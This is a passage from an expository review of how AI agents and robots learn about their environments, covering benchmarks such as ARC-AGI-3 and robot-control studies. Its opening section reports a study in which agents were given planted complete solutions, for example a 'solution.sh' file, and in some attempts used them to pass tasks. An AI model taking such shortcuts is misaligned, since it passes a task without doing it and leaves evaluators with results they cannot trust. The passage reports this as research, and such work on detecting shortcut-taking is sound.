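An agent may also find something useful by chance. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting complete solutions where agents were likely to see them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, they added a command whose help text promised the complete solution. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

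| Tasks | Attempts that revealed the solution | Attempts that used it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Two other models had a similar gap between seeing the solution and using it. To check whether the agents passed over solutions because they suspected a trap, the researchers had another model examine their reasoning. It found no suspicion, and in most cases the agents mentioned the solution only in passing or not at all. This is not conclusive, because a model trained to avoid cheating might skip the solution without comment. But agents were no more likely to use the solution when it was in an innocent-looking file called "README.md".

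The models could use the file when something drew their attention to it. In Terminal-Bench, asking them whether anything they had seen was relevant raised use from 37 to 53 per cent, and telling them to run the file raised it to 95 per cent. More reasoning also helped. A prompt to investigate every file worked better than a basic prompt and also raised success on the ordinary tasks from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent.

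Engländer and colleagues found that the agents they tested often failed to react to unrequested information. They call current agents "open-loop sequence generators", which goes too far because agents do respond to error messages. The researchers suspect that the failure comes from training on successful records, in which the results of an action nearly always fit the plan. They tried three kinds of imitation training to correct it, and none worked. They didn't test any of the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

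### Asking what the agent has learned

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested agents' knowledge of an environment separately from their success in it. They built 30 text games with rooms, containers and locked doors, and gave agents 224 tasks that together covered nearly everything in the games. Afterwards they asked the agents 1,967 questions, such as where an object was, which rooms were connected and which key fitted a lock.

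A model's success at the tasks poorly predicted how well it answered the questions. GPT-5.1 completed 69 per cent of the tasks and answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34 per cent but answered 59 per cent correctly.

The scoring may explain part of this difference. If an agent had no chance to observe a fact, the correct answer was that it lacked the information. An agent that completes few tasks probably observes less, so it can get more questions right by giving that answer.

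The marking also complicates the researchers' conclusion that agents' main weakness is too little exploration. Agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying something, such as whether a box was locked. But the marking already allowed for cases where an agent had never tried the box, so a wrong answer means that the agent misremembered or misinterpreted what it saw, or claimed to know something it didn't.

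Liu and colleagues also compared agents that kept their full history with agents that used separate memory systems. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 64 per cent of the tasks with its full history and 43 to 54 per cent with the memory systems, but its quiz scores hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the systems' summaries left out details the agents needed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games designed to test how efficiently a system learns an environment it has never seen. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: pressing one of five keys, selecting a cell and undoing a move (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on having read about them.

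In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers changes the symbol, and moving uses energy, which the player can restore at single-use refuelling stations. The player has to discover all of this by acting. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. People with no training solved every game.

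A system's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as how many levels it completes. For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1.15. The human figure is the median for people playing the game for the first time. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1.

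Suppose people typically need 20 actions for each level of a six-level game. An agent completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 25 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 21 ≈ 0.16.

An agent can complete half the levels and score only 16 per cent, so a low score doesn't mean that it learned nothing. An ordinary person wouldn't usually score 100 per cent either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

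### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest among the models, at 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize initially compared each system with the second-best human on each level. It explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this gave too much weight to lucky runs, so in April it began comparing systems with more typical human play. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest under the new rules, at about 0.5 per cent.

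Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives models from every developer the same basic interface.

Practice on similar games may account for part of this rise. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models whose training data ended before the games came out score at most 30 per cent on the basic harness. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had, intentionally or not, trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' numerical colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Astra's score comes from a set of games separate from the 25 public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough to achieve it. But a developer could still train a model on the public games and similar ones.

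### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize also tested Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Developers can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and the table shows five of the six settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
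| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

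OpenAI had criticised the official harness in July for discarding reasoning after each action and dropping the oldest moves when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

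Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these were different tests and that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The figure to compare with earlier models' scores is 62.7 per cent.

At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It wrote compact notes on the rules, the positions of objects and its plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened.

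Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this kind of checking. The agent writes its theory of the game as a program, and the harness runs all past moves through it to find wrong predictions. The agent can then use the program to search for a plan. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails, so the agent can revise its theory. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent on the public games with Schema, compared with 58.7 per cent in its usual coding harness.

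The researchers also removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9 per cent. The score fell to 58.8 per cent when the agent described its theory in prose, and to 52.4 per cent when the harness didn't stop after a wrong prediction. In the game with refuelling stations, the agent without this check assumed it could use each station repeatedly. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. Like the woman with the empty mug, the full system interrupts its action after an error and changes what it expects next time, although it stores its revised expectations in a program.

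### Passive pretraining or missing practice and memory

These results bear on why the early agents did so badly. They may have struggled because learning mostly from fixed records made them poor at investigating, or because they lacked practice at investigating and a way to keep what they found.

The harness results favour the second explanation. Astra's pretraining was the same on both harnesses, and Fable 5's was the same with and without Schema. Passive pretraining therefore can't explain the part of the deficit that disappeared when only the harness changed. It also didn't prevent Astra from eventually needing fewer actions than a typical person.

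Passive pretraining may still have left a gap that later training had to fill. Letting a model act was not enough to fill it, since reinforcement learning on tasks made Ye's small models explore less, though they improved when the training also rewarded discovery. Engländer and colleagues don't know whether pretraining fails to produce curiosity or later training suppresses it, because they can't test a model as an agent straight after pretraining. A better test would give copies of one pretrained model different kinds of interactive training, then compare them on the same new games with the same harness.

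### What turn-based tests leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Some of what the games omit is central to the case for embodiment.

Nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game changes until the player acts, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. A person lifting a mug to drink has to correct her arm before the mug hits her teeth. A score based on the number of actions therefore doesn't measure whether a system could respond in time.

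The games also have no noise. The player sees the exact colour of every cell, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Schema relies on this when it treats a wrong prediction as evidence against its program. With a camera and a moving arm, nearly every prediction would be slightly wrong, and the system would have to decide which errors mattered. Active inference handles this by weighting errors according to their precision.

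Mistakes in these games do little harm. An agent that runs out of energy learns something about refuelling stations, and some games let it undo a move. A robot could learn that a cup is fragile in the same way, but it would break the cup. Exploring everything may therefore work well for an agent in a game but be dangerous for a robot in a kitchen.

Finally, the tests involve no physical contact, so a model could discover every rule of an ARC-AGI-3 game without learning how hard to grip a wet cup. In these games, a command to move left moves the piece left unless the rules prevent it. Zhu and Cai point out that physical systems also have to cope with uncertain sensors, inaccurate movements and wear.

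## Robots that start from language and video

Robots have to deal with the noise, delay and physical contact that turn-based games leave out. They also let developers test how much a system can learn passively, by training a controller on a large amount of recorded text or video, adding some robot data, and seeing what it can do with real objects.

### Planning with a model that learned from video

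In his criticism of language models, LeCun proposed using a world model to predict the results of different actions and pick the best. He and his colleagues at Meta later built such a system, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. An encoder turns the visible parts of a partly hidden clip into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for the hidden patches. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the correct numbers. Changing the copy slowly helps prevent the encoder from giving every clip the same numbers, which would make the task trivial. Because the network doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass.

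After this stage, the network can predict missing parts of a scene, but it has no input for an action. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. For each frame, this predictor received the encoded image, the position of the gripper, and the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening before the next frame. It then predicted the next encoded image. It was also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, which reduces the build-up of errors. The recordings included failed attempts, and no labels showed which attempts had succeeded. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned".

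To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then imagines the effect of many possible actions and scores each one by

distance = ‖predicted image code − goal image code‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers and the goal was (3, 1). If the model predicted (2, 1) after a move to the left and (0, 2) after a move to the right, the distances would be 1 and 4, so the robot should move left. The real lists have 360,448 numbers. The system tries 800 actions, concentrates its next 800 around the best of them, and goes through ten such rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

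The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the full collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
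| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, and it collected none of that data itself. A fairly small record of someone else's actions was enough to connect what it had learned from video with the movements of a robot arm. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the video contributed, because the two systems also choose their actions in different ways.

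More video doesn't guarantee better control either. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, to the same robot data. It reached the right position in 80 per cent of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates, so a less thorough search may partly explain its failures.

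People also did some of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied extra photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination. The model must infer from the picture which way a command will move the arm, and it makes mistakes when the arm's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, which is far too slow to stop a rising mug. All these results come from Meta's own tests.

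### Turning a language model into a controller

A vision-language-action model starts from a network that has already learned to connect text with images. Developers train it further on robot recordings until it can take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements. RT-2, an early example, represents movements as tokens. For example, developers could divide the range from 10 centimetres backwards to 10 centimetres forwards into 256 intervals and give each one a token. A forward movement of 3 centimetres would fall in the 167th interval, and the model could output that interval's token as it would output a word.

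Some newer models, such as π0.5, add a separate network that produces a series of movements at once. It starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into movements like those in the demonstrations. *Failing Forward* (2026) says that π0.5 and its predecessor combine this method with vision-language pretraining on internet-scale data.

With this pretraining, a robot can need far fewer demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested four controllers on a low-cost arm that had to pick a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. After 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, while ACT, a much smaller controller that doesn't start from a language model, succeeded in one of 40. But after 100 demonstrations ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts (92.5 per cent), while π0.5 reached only 73 per cent after 200. Part of π0.5's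 advantage after 12 demonstrations may come from the robot recordings in its pretraining data.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares a vision-language model adapted directly to robot tasks with one that first went through extra pretraining for robot control. Both took a carrot out of a pot in all ten attempts. Across all the short tasks, the first model succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time and the second 92.5 per cent, and the gap was larger when the task required precise positioning. On tasks that required two arms to work together, the rates were 44 and 72 per cent. A model that starts from text and images can therefore learn simple tasks quickly, but it benefits from more robot training when precision and coordination matter.

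### Predicting what the camera will see

A vision-language-action model can output a movement without predicting what will happen next. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, point out that this gives the model no explicit way to compare the consequences of different actions. A world-action model predicts future observations and produces actions. When told to put the cup in the sink, it might predict images of the cup rising and moving towards the sink, along with the arm movements needed to move it there. Some models generate the images first and then work out the movements from them, while others generate both together. V-JEPA 2-AC only makes predictions, and a separate search chooses the action.

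Wang and colleagues warn that a plausible prediction may not be useful. A model might generate a convincing video of a cup reaching the sink whatever the arm does, as the video networks trained on expert demonstrations tended to do. Even predictions that correctly reflect the arm's action improve behaviour only if the system uses them well.

The evidence on world-action models is mixed. *XGenAct* (2026) presents one that succeeded in 52 per cent of simulated attempts at five tasks, including closing a drawer and a laptop. The best vision-language-action models, including π0.5, succeeded in 26 per cent. But two other world-action models that generate future images reached only 12 and 14 per cent, so predicting images was not enough by itself. XGenAct's developers ran the comparison, varied the camera positions during training, and didn't give π0.5 the camera information that most of the other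 models received.

### A good imitation that rarely moves

Testing a robot takes time because someone has to watch each attempt and put everything back afterwards. Developers would therefore like to judge a controller by how closely it matches demonstrations it wasn't trained on. Cowling compared this offline measure with 930 real attempts at the ball task.

The controller with the lowest offline error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 per cent of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. At the start of a demonstration, the arm rests for a moment before the person moves it, so a controller can learn to keep still when the arm is at rest. This adds little to its error in an offline test, because the next recorded frame arrives whatever the controller does, and the frames soon show the arm moving. On the real robot, keeping still produces the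 same image again, which leads to the same response. Cowling compares this to self-driving cars that fail to set off because, in their training data, a stopped car usually stays stopped.

The held-out demonstrations averaged about 535 frames. Suppose, to simplify, that a controller chose one action per frame and was wrong only on the frame where the movement should begin. It would match 99.8 per cent of the recorded actions but never touch the ball. A single error is enough to cause this failure, even if small errors don't compound.

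When Cowling removed the idle period from the training data, the success rate for matched versions of Diffusion Policy rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The offline measure did not show this improvement.

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, had a milder form of the same problem. After 200 demonstrations, its offline error was almost the same as π0.5's (4.98 and 5.11). When the arm moved at all, the two models succeeded about equally often (71 and 73 per cent). But SmolVLA often failed to start moving, so its overall success rate was 38 per cent, while π0.5's was 73 per cent. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their offline errors differed by only about 1 per cent.

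Cowling used one arm and one task, and measured error over longer series of movements for some controllers than for others, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. This doesn't affect the comparison between SmolVLA and π0.5, because both were measured over 50 steps. Among the attempts in which SmolVLA moved, though, lower offline error did go with more success (rank correlation −0.81).

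Researchers have tried to improve offline tests in two ways. One is to count only the errors made at critical moments. In simulated tests that varied the amount of training data, *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that controllers with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Counting only the errors at critical moments changed the correlation to −0.70, so controllers with lower error tended to succeed more often.

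The other approach lets the controller act inside a world model, which generates the next camera image from the controller's latest movements. The controller can then get into situations that no demonstration contains, but the test is only as reliable as the world model's predictions. *PiL-World* (2026) reports that this approach reduced the error in estimated success rates from 63.2 to 12.0 per cent on three real tasks for two-armed robots.

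Even on a real robot, these controllers run open loop for short periods, meaning they don't adjust to new sensor input. SmolVLA and π0.5 carry out 50 steps before they plan again, which takes about 1.7 seconds at the recorded rate of 30 steps per second. The woman who lifts an empty mug expecting a full one has to correct her movement sooner than that to avoid hitting her teeth.

### Plugging in a cable

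Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a five-fingered robotic hand unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. They tested 281 controllers in about 1,700 real-world attempts and recorded the last stage completed in each.

Controllers that learned to grasp and insert the connector as one skill plugged in the cable in at most 10 per cent of attempts. The best systems used one learned controller to grasp the connector and another to insert it, with ordinary programmed movements in between. Three of these systems succeeded in all ten of their attempts, but with so few attempts, a true success rate of about 70 per cent would also be compatible with the results. The researchers did not test the effect of dividing the task separately from their other changes.

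One of the three successful systems used π0.5, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Another used a 69-million-parameter controller that worked from the three-dimensional shape of the scene and had no language pretraining. The task therefore did not require knowledge from text and images, although such knowledge might matter more for a robot that had to handle many tasks or follow unfamiliar instructions.

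Offline measures again predicted performance poorly. None of the 67 that Abbas and colleagues calculated predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. They suggest that grasps go wrong at first contact, which a recording can't reproduce because its images don't change when the controller makes a mistake. Five related measures of the planned movement's smoothness and directness did predict successful insertion, but only within one family of controllers. Jittery plans led to hovering and misalignment at the socket.

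### Learning to recover

*Failing Forward* notes that vision-language-action models trained only on successful actions often can't recover from an error. Abbas and colleagues therefore added demonstrations in which a person corrected a badly aligned connector before plugging it in. This raised success from 50 to 80 per cent in the system with the small controller, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. Adding both these demonstrations and a second camera raised insertion by π0.5 from 0 to 100 per cent, but this doesn't show how much each change contributed. The robot still learned these corrections passively, from a record that a person had made.

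A robot could learn more about its typical mistakes by practising, but real attempts are slow and can cause damage. In *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead had a vision-language model practise in scenes generated by a video world model. They first trained the vision-language model to navigate, using more than 200,000 clips from video games. During practice, training favoured the attempts that scored better on automated questions about the resulting images. The researchers report that this improved navigation in scenes unlike those in the original training data.

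The learner practised on-policy, but the responses to its actions came from another model's video predictions rather than from the world. If the video model is wrong about what happens when someone pushes a door, the learner can learn the same mistake. The experiment also involved only navigation in virtual scenes, so it doesn't show how much a robot would gain from practising with real objects.

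How well a skill transfers depends on what changes. The small cable controller kept 80 to 100 per cent of its successful insertions when the researchers changed the lighting, the background or the site. Working from shapes rather than colours probably helped. With a tighter socket, its success fell to between 0 and 40 per cent. V-JEPA 2-AC also worked in two new laboratories, although people had chosen the camera position. Both systems faced milder tests than working in a stranger's kitchen, where the objects, layout and forces would all be unfamiliar at once.

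### What the words contribute

A robot may follow an instruction without having connected the words with things. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, examined 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents to see whether the experiments justified claims that the agents had made this connection. They distinguished five things language can do: define the task, describe the situation, choose and order skills, change behaviour in response to new evidence, and help to produce the movement itself.

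SayCan, a system that chooses among skills a robot has already learned, shows why judging which skill would help and judging whether the robot can carry it out need separate tests. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up spilled coffee, and the sponge is in another room. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a relevance of 0.6 and "go to the sponge" 0.3. A separate estimate, based on the robot's training, of whether it can carry out each skill from where it is might be 0.1 for picking up and 0.9 for going. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, which gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sponge first.

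If the robot cleans up the coffee, that doesn't show how much the language model contributed. Guo and colleagues cite CogACT, a vision-language-action model whose success rate changed substantially when its developers replaced the part that generates movements but kept the vision-language part.

| Evidence reported | Papers out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Changing the language-based content changed behaviour | 97 |
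| The content was checked against the scene or a physical constraint | 76 |
| A comparison ruled out the main alternative explanation | 85 |
| An observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later attempt | 30 |

Most papers therefore had some evidence that language made a difference, but only 30 showed language taking part in a full closed loop, and even those did not necessarily show that the later attempt went better.

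Some systems update their descriptions of the world without checking new observations. Statler, for example, keeps a written record of the world's state and may update it based on what an action was meant to do. It could record that a cup is in the sink because the robot tried to put it there, even if the cup fell on the floor. This resembles the self-delusion of the model in the two-box game.

These figures describe the reported experiments, and a system may have abilities that its developers didn't test. Guo and colleagues chose the papers to cover a range of methods, not to represent the whole field, and one author did most of the classification.

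### Whether language can come first

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that human language rests partly on bodily experience. When someone at dinner asks "Where is the salt?", the listener draws on her sense of where she is, how to hold a salt shaker and what the speaker wants. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that action comes before language in humans, an order that vision-language-action models reverse.

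If such a model could work in unfamiliar kitchens as well as a person, it would show that a system can learn language before it learns to act and still act skillfully. This would be strong evidence against the claim that all intelligent systems must learn to act first, as humans do. But it would not show that text alone was enough, because these models also learn from images and robot recordings. It would also leave open whether the model's words were grounded before the robot training or became grounded through it.

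The failures of current robots don't settle the matter either. The version of Diffusion Policy that failed to start in 96 per cent of its attempts had no language pretraining, whereas π0.5, which had it, always started. Idle frames, camera positions and the way developers represent movements can all make a robot fail, whatever order it learned in.

V-JEPA 2 roughly follows the human order, in which vision comes before language. Its encoder was trained on video without any language, and Assran and colleagues later connected it to a language model. The combination achieved some of the best results for its size on questions about videos, so language can be added to a visual model that was trained first. But the encoder was trained only on video, without taking any actions, and the language model had already been trained on text, so the result doesn't test whether language has to build on action.

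A more direct test would measure whether learning to act improves what a model can say. Researchers could train one copy of a vision-language model on robot recordings with the true commands and another on the same images with mismatched commands. They could then ask both copies about situations that neither the text nor the recordings describe, such as whether a gripper will drop a wet cup if it speeds up. If only the first copy's answers improved, the improvement would have come from learning how actions relate to results. If both improved equally, the extra images or practice would be a better explanation, as in the household game where training on the wrong outcomes helped almost as much as training on the right ones.

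Kadambi and colleagues also claim that models need internal states, like hunger or body temperature, to generalise as humans do. None of the robots described here has to keep such states within limits. Their success with balls and cables is too narrow to refute the claim, but it would be strong evidence against it if a robot with no such states to regulate handled new situations as broadly as people do.
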